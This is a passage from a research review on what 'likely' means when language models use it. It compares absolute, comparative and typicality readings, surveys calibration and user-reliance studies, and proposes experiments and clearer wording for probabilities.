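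*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 was better calibrated on two datasets when it gave four guesses instead of one, but worse on a third. Jhang's own experiments instead asked models for five weighted estimates of the probability of a single statement. This made answers at the very ends of the scale less common in all 15 setups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The drawback was that models also responded less to new evidence in most setups.

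A verbalized distribution gives the leading answer's probability and the size of its lead, which are the numbers needed to test "likely". But Wang and colleagues did not ask their models to describe any of these answers in words.

### Do token probabilities follow stated odds?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from some models, but they are not necessarily the model's beliefs about the world.

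Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested whether language models' probabilities match the odds stated in a prompt. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model continues the sentence with the color he draws. The chance of red is about 50 percent, but GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7 percent. Other prompts described lightning striking one of two species of tree, or a whole number drawn at random from a range of several equally probable values.

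The researchers compared the models with simple rules, such as putting all the probability on the more common option. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever option came first in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose whichever came second. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, a summary by the same team, gives the average distance between the models' probabilities and the correct ones. For example, if the correct probabilities are 34 and 66 percent, an answer of 30 and 70 percent has a distance of 0.06, and an answer of 0 and 100 percent, 0.48. The six models averaged between 0.40 and 0.50, while randomly assigned probabilities averaged 0.27.

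Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. When asked to simulate a random event such as a die roll, both models always gave a possible result, but their token probabilities did not match the odds.

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how Llama-3.3-70B completes a sentence containing "most likely". The prompt gave the model statistics about hospital workers that implied a probability of about 15 percent for burnout, 11 percent for anxiety and 5 percent for depression. The model then had to continue a reply that ended "Sam is most likely to suffer from", and it assigned "anxiety" a token probability of 99 percent. On a multiple-choice question about the probability of anxiety, based on the same statistics, it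 assigned a token probability of 99.96 percent to the correct answer, 11 percent.

"Sam is most likely to suffer from" has only one correct continuation, the most probable condition, even though that condition has a probability of just 15 percent. A token probability near 100 percent can therefore be correct here, and the mistake was choosing anxiety. In the marble example, "grabbed a marble the color" describes a random draw, so a model that imitates the draw should continue with "blue" about half of the time.

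Llama then calculated 14.56 percent for burnout and 10.54 percent for anxiety, but concluded that anxiety had the highest rate and that Sam was "most likely" to suffer from it. It justified "most likely" by comparing rates, even though burnout was higher in its own figures. This answer is weak evidence about how the model uses "likely", because the researchers had used "most likely" first and the word "most" already suggests a comparison.

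### Failing to answer in requested proportions

A model can also have the right probabilities and still not act on them. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, repeating each request 100 times. All eight answered "0" nearly every time when the requested probability of "1" was 49 percent, and switched to "1" when it was just above 50 percent. Raising the randomness setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum had almost no effect.

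In a more realistic problem, models had to assign a piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B so that the overall results would split 40 to 60. All five models worked out that they should choose A 40 percent of the time, but they almost never chose A.

Another experiment by Yang and Zhang resembles a test of the comparative reading. It fixed the requested probability of "1" at 40 percent and varied the other two:

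| Requested "0" | Requested "1" | Requested "2" | What five models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | Almost always answered "0" |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | The share of "0" answers ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the model |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | Almost always answered "1" |

How often the models answered "1" clearly depended on the other options, since the probability requested for "1" never changed. But the researchers recorded the models' answers, not their use of probability words. A model that always answers "1" because it is the most probable option might still deny that "1" is likely, since 40 percent is less than half.

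### Token probability, stated probability and choice of word

Suppose a model reads that diagnosis A has a probability of 35 percent and its strongest rival 25 percent. Researchers could measure three different things, and none of them determines the others:

| Measure | How to obtain it | A possible result for diagnosis A |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of "A" as the next token after "The leading diagnosis is" | 99% |
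| Stated probability | Ask for the probability of A | 35% |
| Choice of word | Ask whether A is likely | Yes or no |

Everything in this table would be consistent. The token probability is high because A is the correct way to complete the sentence, and the stated probability is correct too. The choice of word depends on which meaning of "likely" the model uses.

Token probabilities have other weaknesses as a measure of belief. A model can divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so that each seems less probable than a competing diagnosis with only one name. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this problem. Wording can also affect these probabilities more than meaning does. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under certain conditions models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket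 from "the brake", which is impossible, than from "the explorer", which is improbable.

Sampling many full answers and grouping them by meaning avoids the problem of different names. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this works well for base models, which have learned only to predict text. If 70 percent of a base model's answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer has roughly a 70 percent chance of being right. The match became unreliable after the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and when models reasoned step by step.

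*Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the only theoretically sound way to get probabilities of events from a model is to have it include them in its answer. That is a good reason to use stated probabilities in a study of "likely", but they can't replace the word itself, because a model that states 35 percent could use any of the three readings of "likely". The values that VOCAL learns from right and wrong answers can't replace it either, because they reflect how often answers with a given phrase were correct, not which alternative answers the model considered.

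### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that language models have a "typicality bias", which sounds like the typicality reading but concerns something else. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. According to the paper, raters tend to prefer familiar, conventional text. It describes the rating r of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π(y | x) + noise

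Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π(y | x) is the probability a base model gives the text, used as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above 0, typical text gets higher ratings than equally good but less typical text. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

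Training on such ratings exaggerates the base model's preferences. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to π raised to the power γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If a base model would tell one joke 60 percent of the time and an equally good one 40 percent of the time, a γ of 2 changes this to 69 and 31 percent, and a γ of 5 to 88 and 12 percent. This would help to explain why a chatbot may tell the same coffee joke five times in a row. The paper's remedy is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

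Typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text, is different from the typicality reading, which concerns the outcomes that "likely" describes. Suppose the probability distribution for a delivery time is a bell curve that peaks at 100 days. On the typicality reading, "95 to 105 days" is likely because it surrounds the peak. Raters with typicality bias would favor whichever sentence they found more familiar, even if it described a time far from the peak. Familiarity might explain why Llama preferred anxiety to burnout, but that would be a preference for a diagnosis rather than a meaning of "likely".

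People often write "likely" about central values, so a model that imitates them may learn the typicality reading. Raters who like familiar phrasing may then reinforce it. Researchers could check this by giving the same test to a base model and the chatbot trained from it.

### A test with separate outcomes

To find out which reading a model uses, researchers can adapt the raffle and sea-level experiments on people. As with the spinners suggested earlier, the central comparison keeps the focal outcome at 30 percent and gives it either one rival at 70 percent or seven at 10 percent each. A third item, with one strong rival and six weak ones, shows whether the strongest rival or the number of outcomes matters:

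| Focal outcome | Rivals | Lead over strongest rival | Absolute reading | Comparative reading | Threshold of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | one at 70% | −40 points | not likely | not likely | not likely |
| 30% | seven at 10% | +20 points | not likely | likely | likely |
| 30% | one at 64%, six at 1% | −34 points | not likely | not likely | likely |
| 50% | five at 10% | +40 points | not likely | likely | likely |
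| 70% | one at 30% | +40 points | likely | likely | likely |

The model should read all the probabilities and then answer a question such as "Is it accurate to say that outcome A is likely?" In a separate version, the model could describe A in a sentence without numbers, which would show whether it uses "likely" on its own.

### Adding the middle and tails of a quantity

Testing the typicality reading requires ranges that differ in position but not in probability. One way to get them is to cut a bell curve into five equally probable parts. If the average delivery time is 100 days and the standard deviation is 20 days, the ranges 40–83, 83–95, 95–105, 105–117 and 117–160 days each have a probability of about 20 percent. None is likely on the absolute reading, and none is meaningfully more probable than the others. If the model calls only the middle range likely, it must be because of the range's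 position or the height of the curve there. Giving every range two ends also avoids comparing "between" with "less than", a difference in wording that may have affected people's answers.

A harder version uses only three ranges, 40–96, 96–104 and 104–160 days. The middle range has a probability of 16 percent, and the other two have about 42 percent each. If a model still labels only the middle range "likely", it would be following the typicality reading even though each of the other ranges is more probable.

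The height of the curve could also explain both results, so the test should include a curve with two peaks and a dip in the middle, because position and height would then predict different results.

### Telling the readings apart with a regression

With enough items, including many with more than two outcomes, researchers can estimate how much each factor matters. Let P be the chance that the model accepts "likely", p the focal probability in percent, and q the probability of the strongest rival. Let M be 1 for the middle range of a quantity and 0 for every other outcome. A logistic regression is then

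log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·p + β₂·(p − q) + β₃·M

Each reading predicts a different pattern:

| Reading | β₁ (own probability) | β₂ (lead) | β₃ (middle position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Comparative | about 0 | positive | about 0 |
| Typicality, for quantities | about 0 | about 0 | positive |

For example, an outcome with a 30 percent chance could have seven rivals at 10 percent each or a single rival at 70 percent. If β₂ is 0.1 and the other coefficients are 0, the model accepts "likely" 88 percent of the time in the first case and 2 percent of the time in the second. If β₁ is 0.1, β₀ is −6 and the rest are 0, it accepts "likely" 5 percent of the time in both cases. A model could also mix the readings, as people seem to, in which case more than one coefficient would be positive.

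Researchers should plan from the start to include the number of outcomes as an additional factor, to detect a threshold that falls as outcomes are added. They should also plan to try replacing p − q with the ratio of p to q, or with an indicator of whether A leads. If a model's answers follow a perfectly sharp rule, the best-fitting coefficients of a logistic regression are infinite. This could well happen, since GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same estimates in the study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues. A rating of how well "likely" fits, from 0 to 100, would make gradual differences easier to see.

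### Asking the model to interpret the word

A model may use "likely" in one sense and interpret it in another, so the test needs a second half that measures how the model interprets the word.

One task could describe two bags. The first has 30 red marbles and 70 blue ones, and the second has 30 red marbles and 10 of each of seven other colors. Someone looks into one of the bags and says, "If you draw a marble, it is likely to be red." The model is then asked which bag the person looked into. The comparative reading points to the second bag, but the absolute reading gives no reason to prefer either, so the task should allow the model to answer that it can't tell.

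In another task, the model reads only that an expert considers A likely, along with the names of either one or seven alternatives, and then gives a probability for every outcome. A model that uses the absolute reading should put A well above 50 percent in both cases, while one that uses the comparative reading could put A much lower when there are seven alternatives. For quantities, the model could read that "95 to 105 days is likely" and estimate the probability of that range.

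Researchers should ask for the probability of every outcome in some sessions and for A's probability alone in others. Asking about A alone may lead the model to answer as if there were only two outcomes, while asking about every outcome may lower A's probability because the total must be 100 percent.

### Controls

Test questions must use new content with invented names, because a model may have seen published experiments during training, and its training may also affect how likely it rates a real disease. Each name should appear equally often as the focal outcome, as a strong rival and as a weak rival, in case the model is biased toward some names.

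The order of the outcomes should vary too. Yang and Zhang requested equal probabilities for two words. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a particular word 75.5 percent of the time when that word came first and 62.6 percent when it came second.

The prompt should not define 50 as a coin flip, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* does, or offer "about as likely as not" as an option, since both suggest a choice between two outcomes.

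Researchers should ask each question many times, in a new session each time. Mondal and colleagues found that mentioning an earlier, unrelated roll of a die changed the token probabilities for the next one, so an earlier answer could easily affect a later one. If the true rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 50 repetitions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. More repetitions reduce this error but measure only how the model responds to one set of names and numbers, so adding new items is usually more useful.

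Researchers should also have the model repeat the outcome's stated probability in a separate session. If it correctly gives 30 percent in both versions but labels the outcome "likely" only when each alternative has a low probability, a misread number can't explain the difference.

People should answer the same items as the models. Earlier experiments used other wordings and scales, so comparing a model with their published averages would mix differences between people and models with differences between questions. The human answers may not follow one fixed rule. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) compared people with a computer model that uses fixed thresholds for probability words. People judged statements about where a player thought a key was, in scenes with several boxes, and seemed to shift their thresholds with the context. For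 instance, they accepted that the player was "uncertain" even when the player seemed to think the key was quite likely to be in one box.

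## What do users take a model's "likely" to mean, and what reduces misreading?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether users take a chatbot's "likely" to mean "probable" or "more probable than the alternatives". Researchers have measured how strongly people believe a model's answers and how they respond to hedges such as "I'm not sure". Others have tested ways to make probability words clearer, mostly in reports written by people.

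### How much do users believe an answer?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read models' answers and estimate the probability that each was right. Some saw answers to four-option exam questions from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For exam questions, this was the token probability of the chosen option divided by the sum of the token probabilities for all four options.

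In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. For exam questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 or 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The explanations did not convey the useful information the models had about which answers to doubt.

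The other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching phrases to confidence would help, although the analysis reused existing judgments rather than testing new users. Participants' own exam answers did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

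The exam questions had four possible answers, but participants judged only the one the model chose and never saw the others' probabilities. A model that writes "The answer is C" has picked C because it was more probable than A, B or D, but its probability may be only 40 percent. A user who takes this to mean that C is almost certainly right has mistaken a comparison for a high probability, even though the model never used the word "likely". This misreading could explain some of the overestimation, but the experiment did not test it.

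### Hedges and reliance

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether a response was right.

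| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the study does not show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged responses within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect on agreement, lowering it from 84.7 to 70.9 percent. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged responses, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every response.

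When a question has only two possible answers, doubt about "yes" is support for "no". But when there are five possible diagnoses, a user who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems to be A" learns nothing about which of the other four to consider. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a later experiment on explanations and sources, also used questions with two possible answers.

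More detail about uncertainty does not always make people more cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Different groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, for each word, or no score. Scores for each word made people agree with the model more, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and none gave probabilities for competing answers.

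### When the model and the user mean different things

Suppose a model tells a user that diagnosis A is "likely". Tests for the other four diagnoses cost $200 in total. If the user skips the tests and has one of those four, the delay costs $500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the tests are always right and prevent the whole loss. If p is the probability of A, testing is worthwhile when

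(1 − p) × $500 > $200

which means when p is below 60 percent.

If A has a probability of 35 percent, skipping the tests costs $325 on average, so the user should pay the $200. A user who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent expects skipping to cost only $150, so they skip the tests and lose $125 more on average than if they had paid for them.

A model and its user can each give "likely" an absolute or a comparative reading, so there are four combinations. In the table, "likely" is assumed to mean 70 percent to a model or user with the absolute reading, and 35 percent to one with the comparative reading when it describes a leading diagnosis.

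| Model's meaning | User's reading | True probability of A | User's estimate | User's choice | Average avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute | 70% | 70% | Skip | $0 |
| Absolute | Comparative | 70% | 35% | Test | $50 |
| Comparative | Absolute | 35% | 70% | Skip | $125 |
| Comparative | Comparative | 35% | 35% | Test | $0 |

The last row is a little too favorable. A user who understands that A is more likely than each of four alternatives knows only that its probability is above 20 percent. Skipping the tests could cost almost $400 on average or almost nothing, and the user can't tell which from the word alone. But the word would be enough to decide which diagnosis to test for first, if all the tests cost the same and all the conditions are equally serious.

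The costs determine whether a misreading matters. If the loss is $500, confusing 35 percent with 70 percent changes the decision only if the tests cost between $150 and $325. Cheaper tests are worthwhile at either probability, and more expensive ones at neither.

Words for low probabilities can cause the opposite mistake. A model using the absolute reading might call diagnosis A "unlikely" at 35 percent, and a user with the comparative reading could conclude that another diagnosis is more probable.

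We don't know how common each combination is. In the road-cost studies, people who read only that experts considered a cost range "likely" estimated its probability at just over 70 percent, which suggests that listeners lean toward the absolute reading. If users interpret chatbots the same way, the combination in the third row is the main danger. But they may not, because those studies used human experts' statements about construction costs, and seeing a list of diagnoses may encourage users to compare them.

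### Do fixed scales help?

One way to reduce misreading is to give each probability word an official numerical range. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 members of the public in *Verbal probabilities*. Participants read eight sentences from intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. One group could open the full scale in a new window, another could hover over a word to see its range, a third saw the range in brackets after the word, and a fourth had no guide.

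The researchers measured how closely each participant's range matched the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. For example, 1–15 percent and 5–20 percent overlap by 10 points and span 19, so the match is 53 percent. The average match was 66 percent with brackets and 32 percent with no guide. The separate table and the hover text did not substantially improve the match. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, on climate reports, in which participants opened the table only one time in eight.

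Part of the mismatch comes from the formula for scoring agreement. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 65–75 percent agrees with the official 55–80 percent but scores only 40 percent because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, criticize the formula for this and count such an answer as a full match. With their formula, agreement was higher in the data from Wintle and colleagues, but the effect of the format was the same.

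Mandel and Irwin also tested NATO's scale on 1,202 people. All participants first saw the scale, some without its numbers, and then read a forecast containing a word, a numerical range or both. Agreement was better when the forecast included a numerical range than when it used only a word, and adding the word to the range brought no benefit.

These results favor numbers, but agreement is a limited test because a participant who reads "likely (55–80%)" and is asked what the authors meant can copy the range. The experiments did not check whether the numbers helped people make better decisions.

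The forecast in Mandel and Irwin's experiment was that half of 1,000 civilians would survive, or that half would die. The number of survivors could take many values, so "half will survive" might mean exactly 500, about 500 or at least 500. Each of these has a different probability, and the scale doesn't specify which one the analyst means.

### Words with numbers attached

Studies disagree about whether a word and a number together work better than a number alone. Mandel and Irwin found no difference. They also describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated a cancer treatment's risks far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. By contrast, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* reports that people's estimates were more accurate with both than with a number alone.

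That last paper is the most relevant to questions with many outcomes because its participants chose outcomes from a distribution. They still preferred high values when "unlikely" came with a number, so adding a number can improve people's estimates while the word still draws their attention to the extremes.

It also matters which number a chatbot puts in brackets after a probability word. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the brackets held the scale's range for the word. A model might call diagnosis A "likely" because, at 35%, it is the most probable of several. If software then automatically adds "(55–80%)", the ambiguous statement becomes false. "Likely (35%)" gives A's own probability and lets the reader see that "likely" does not mean "more probable than not" here.

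### Training a model to match its hedges to its confidence

A scale is useful only if the model picks words that match its actual confidence. In October 2025, Eikema and colleagues developed a training method for this, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured confidence in an answer as the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They then added the matching phrase from a scale, such as "very likely" for 80 to 90 percent, and trained the model on the results.

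They measured success with a faithfulness score. For a single claim, it is

1 − |D − C|

where C is the model's confidence and D is how confident the wording sounds, both from 0 to 1. A claim that sounds 95 percent sure when the confidence is 35 percent scores 0.4. The overall score gives equal weight to each band of confidence, and a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence gets about 0.5.

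Training raised the score of OLMo 2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it to only 0.58. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 23.6 to 21.9 percent. METAFAITH prompts models to reflect on their own confidence, and Eikema and colleagues describe its gains as modest.

The training did not use correct answers, so a model that is consistently wrong learns to sound certain. The researchers also did not test users. GPT-5 used the same scale to judge how confident each answer sounded, so a high score shows that the model follows the scale, but not how readers understand it.

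### How a two-outcome scale misleads when there are many answers

On a scale of this kind, the phrase depends only on an outcome's own probability and not on its rivals, so when there are many outcomes the best answer can get a phrase that sounds like a rejection. This is what the scale in Eikema and colleagues' study does to the five diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
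| A | 35% | "somewhat doubtful" |
| B | 25% | "unlikely" |
| C | 20% | "almost impossible" |
| D | 12% | "almost impossible" |
| E | 8% | "impossible" |

The patient certainly has one of these conditions, but a reader of the last column might think the doctor had ruled out three of them and doubted the rest. "Impossible" is wrong on any reading, since E has a probability of 8 percent. Calling A "somewhat doubtful" is fair on the absolute reading, but it hides that A is the best guess.

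The trained model does answer this way. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This gave the user a name and a reason to reject it, but no better candidate. On the main test set, about 73 percent of the model's answers sounded "somewhat doubtful" or weaker, and 34 percent sounded "impossible". Only 22 percent were correct, so the doubt was often justified. The faithfulness score rewards such wording and does not measure whether the user learns which answer is most likely.

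The ten samples show both which answer is most common and how common it is, so researchers could train a model to report both, as in "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but there's only about a 25 percent chance that's right." They would then also need to score whether the model calls an answer its best guess only when that answer is the most common one in the samples.

### Naming the rivals

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of naming the alternative outcomes. Participants solved multiple-choice problems with help from an AI that was right on six of ten problems. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation or the probability of every option. Each group had 20 people.

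| Help | Visual puzzles: correct | Law-school logic: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer plus probabilities for all options | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer alone | 53.5–60.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer plus its explanation | 53.5–60.5% | 72.5% |

For the puzzles, the range covers all the groups with AI help, which did not differ significantly from one another. People who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2 percent for those who read an explanation, but this difference could also be due to chance. On the logic problems, explanations helped a great deal but probabilities did not help.

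Cohen and colleagues also applied a rule to the puzzle answers afterward, using the AI's answer when its lead over the second option was large enough and the participant's own answer otherwise. This would have made 69.5 percent of answers correct, more than either the AI or the participants achieved alone. The size of the lead was evidently informative, and participants didn't make full use of it.

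The study doesn't show whether naming other possible answers prevents misreadings of "likely". Participants saw no probability words and didn't estimate how probable the AI's answer was. They could also try to solve the problems themselves, whereas a patient with a rash often can't diagnose it.

A system can also reveal alternatives less precisely, by showing several complete responses. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that this let users check the responses against each other but had no significant effect on how they perceived the system. One participant took disagreement between responses as a sign of greater knowledge. Without probabilities, users can mistake a model's uncertainty for broad knowledge.

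A ranked list is already practical when there are dozens of possible answers. Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *LAVA*, used GPT-5 to identify causes of death from interviews with relatives. The model could name up to five causes, ranked and marked with high, medium or low confidence. For adults, its first choice among 34 possible causes was right 48.6 percent of the time on average. Summarizing a typical first choice as "The likely cause was a stroke" could therefore mislead a reader who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent.

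Chen and colleagues also fitted a probability to each rank at each confidence level, choosing the values so that the overall shares of causes matched those in the training data. Matching the shares is useful for public-health statistics, but a probability fitted this way may not be the chance that the first choice is right for a particular person.

### What each wording commits the speaker to

For the five diagnoses, a model could choose among several wordings:

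| Wording | What the speaker is committed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "A is likely" | A is more probable than not, or A is ahead | Which of the two the speaker means |
| "It's most likely A" | A is ahead, or A is very probable | Which of the two the speaker means |
| "A is the most likely of the five" | A is ahead of each of the other four, so it has more than 20% | How probable A is |
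| "A has about a 35 percent chance" | Something other than A has about 65% | Whether A is ahead |
| "A is the most likely, at about 35 percent" | A is ahead, and something else has about 65% | Which rival is closest, and how close |
| "A is the most likely, at about 35 percent, followed by B at 25" | The same, and A leads B by about 10 points | How the remaining 40% is divided |

"Most likely" by itself is risky because people seem to hear it as a strong endorsement. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists 85 percent for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives a percentage for each of many phrases, apparently how often people relied on an answer that began with it. "It's most likely" has 84 percent, the same as "I am sure it's", while "I'm fairly sure it's" has 68. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little.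 A model that uses "most likely" only to mean "ahead of the others" should add "of the five" or a number.

"A is the most likely, at about 35 percent" gives both A's rank and its probability, and a user can check each separately. The statement would be wrong if B's probability were 40 percent, or if A's were 70 percent. A user can rely on it to decide whether to test, since 35 percent is below the 60 percent cutoff, and which test to do first. But whether A is the most likely depends on how the outcomes are divided, so the model should say what it is comparing A with.

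When estimating a quantity, the model should state the middle estimate separately from the probable range. "The cost will likely be around £110 million" could become "The middle estimate is £110 million, with a 70 percent chance of between £75 million and £145 million." The second version avoids implying that the cost is very likely to be close to £110 million.

Numbers have a drawback too. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. A patient who hears "likely A" may infer that treating A is the sensible next step. "35 percent" doesn't imply this, so a model that gives a number should also say directly if it recommends getting tested.

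Listing all five diagnoses with their probabilities gives the user the most information, but it may have side effects. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, and Windschitl and Chambers found that adding very weak rivals made a raffle player's chances seem better. Researchers could test whether the full list is better than the short version by randomly assigning users one of the two wordings, along with the costs from the testing example, and comparing how often they make the right choice.
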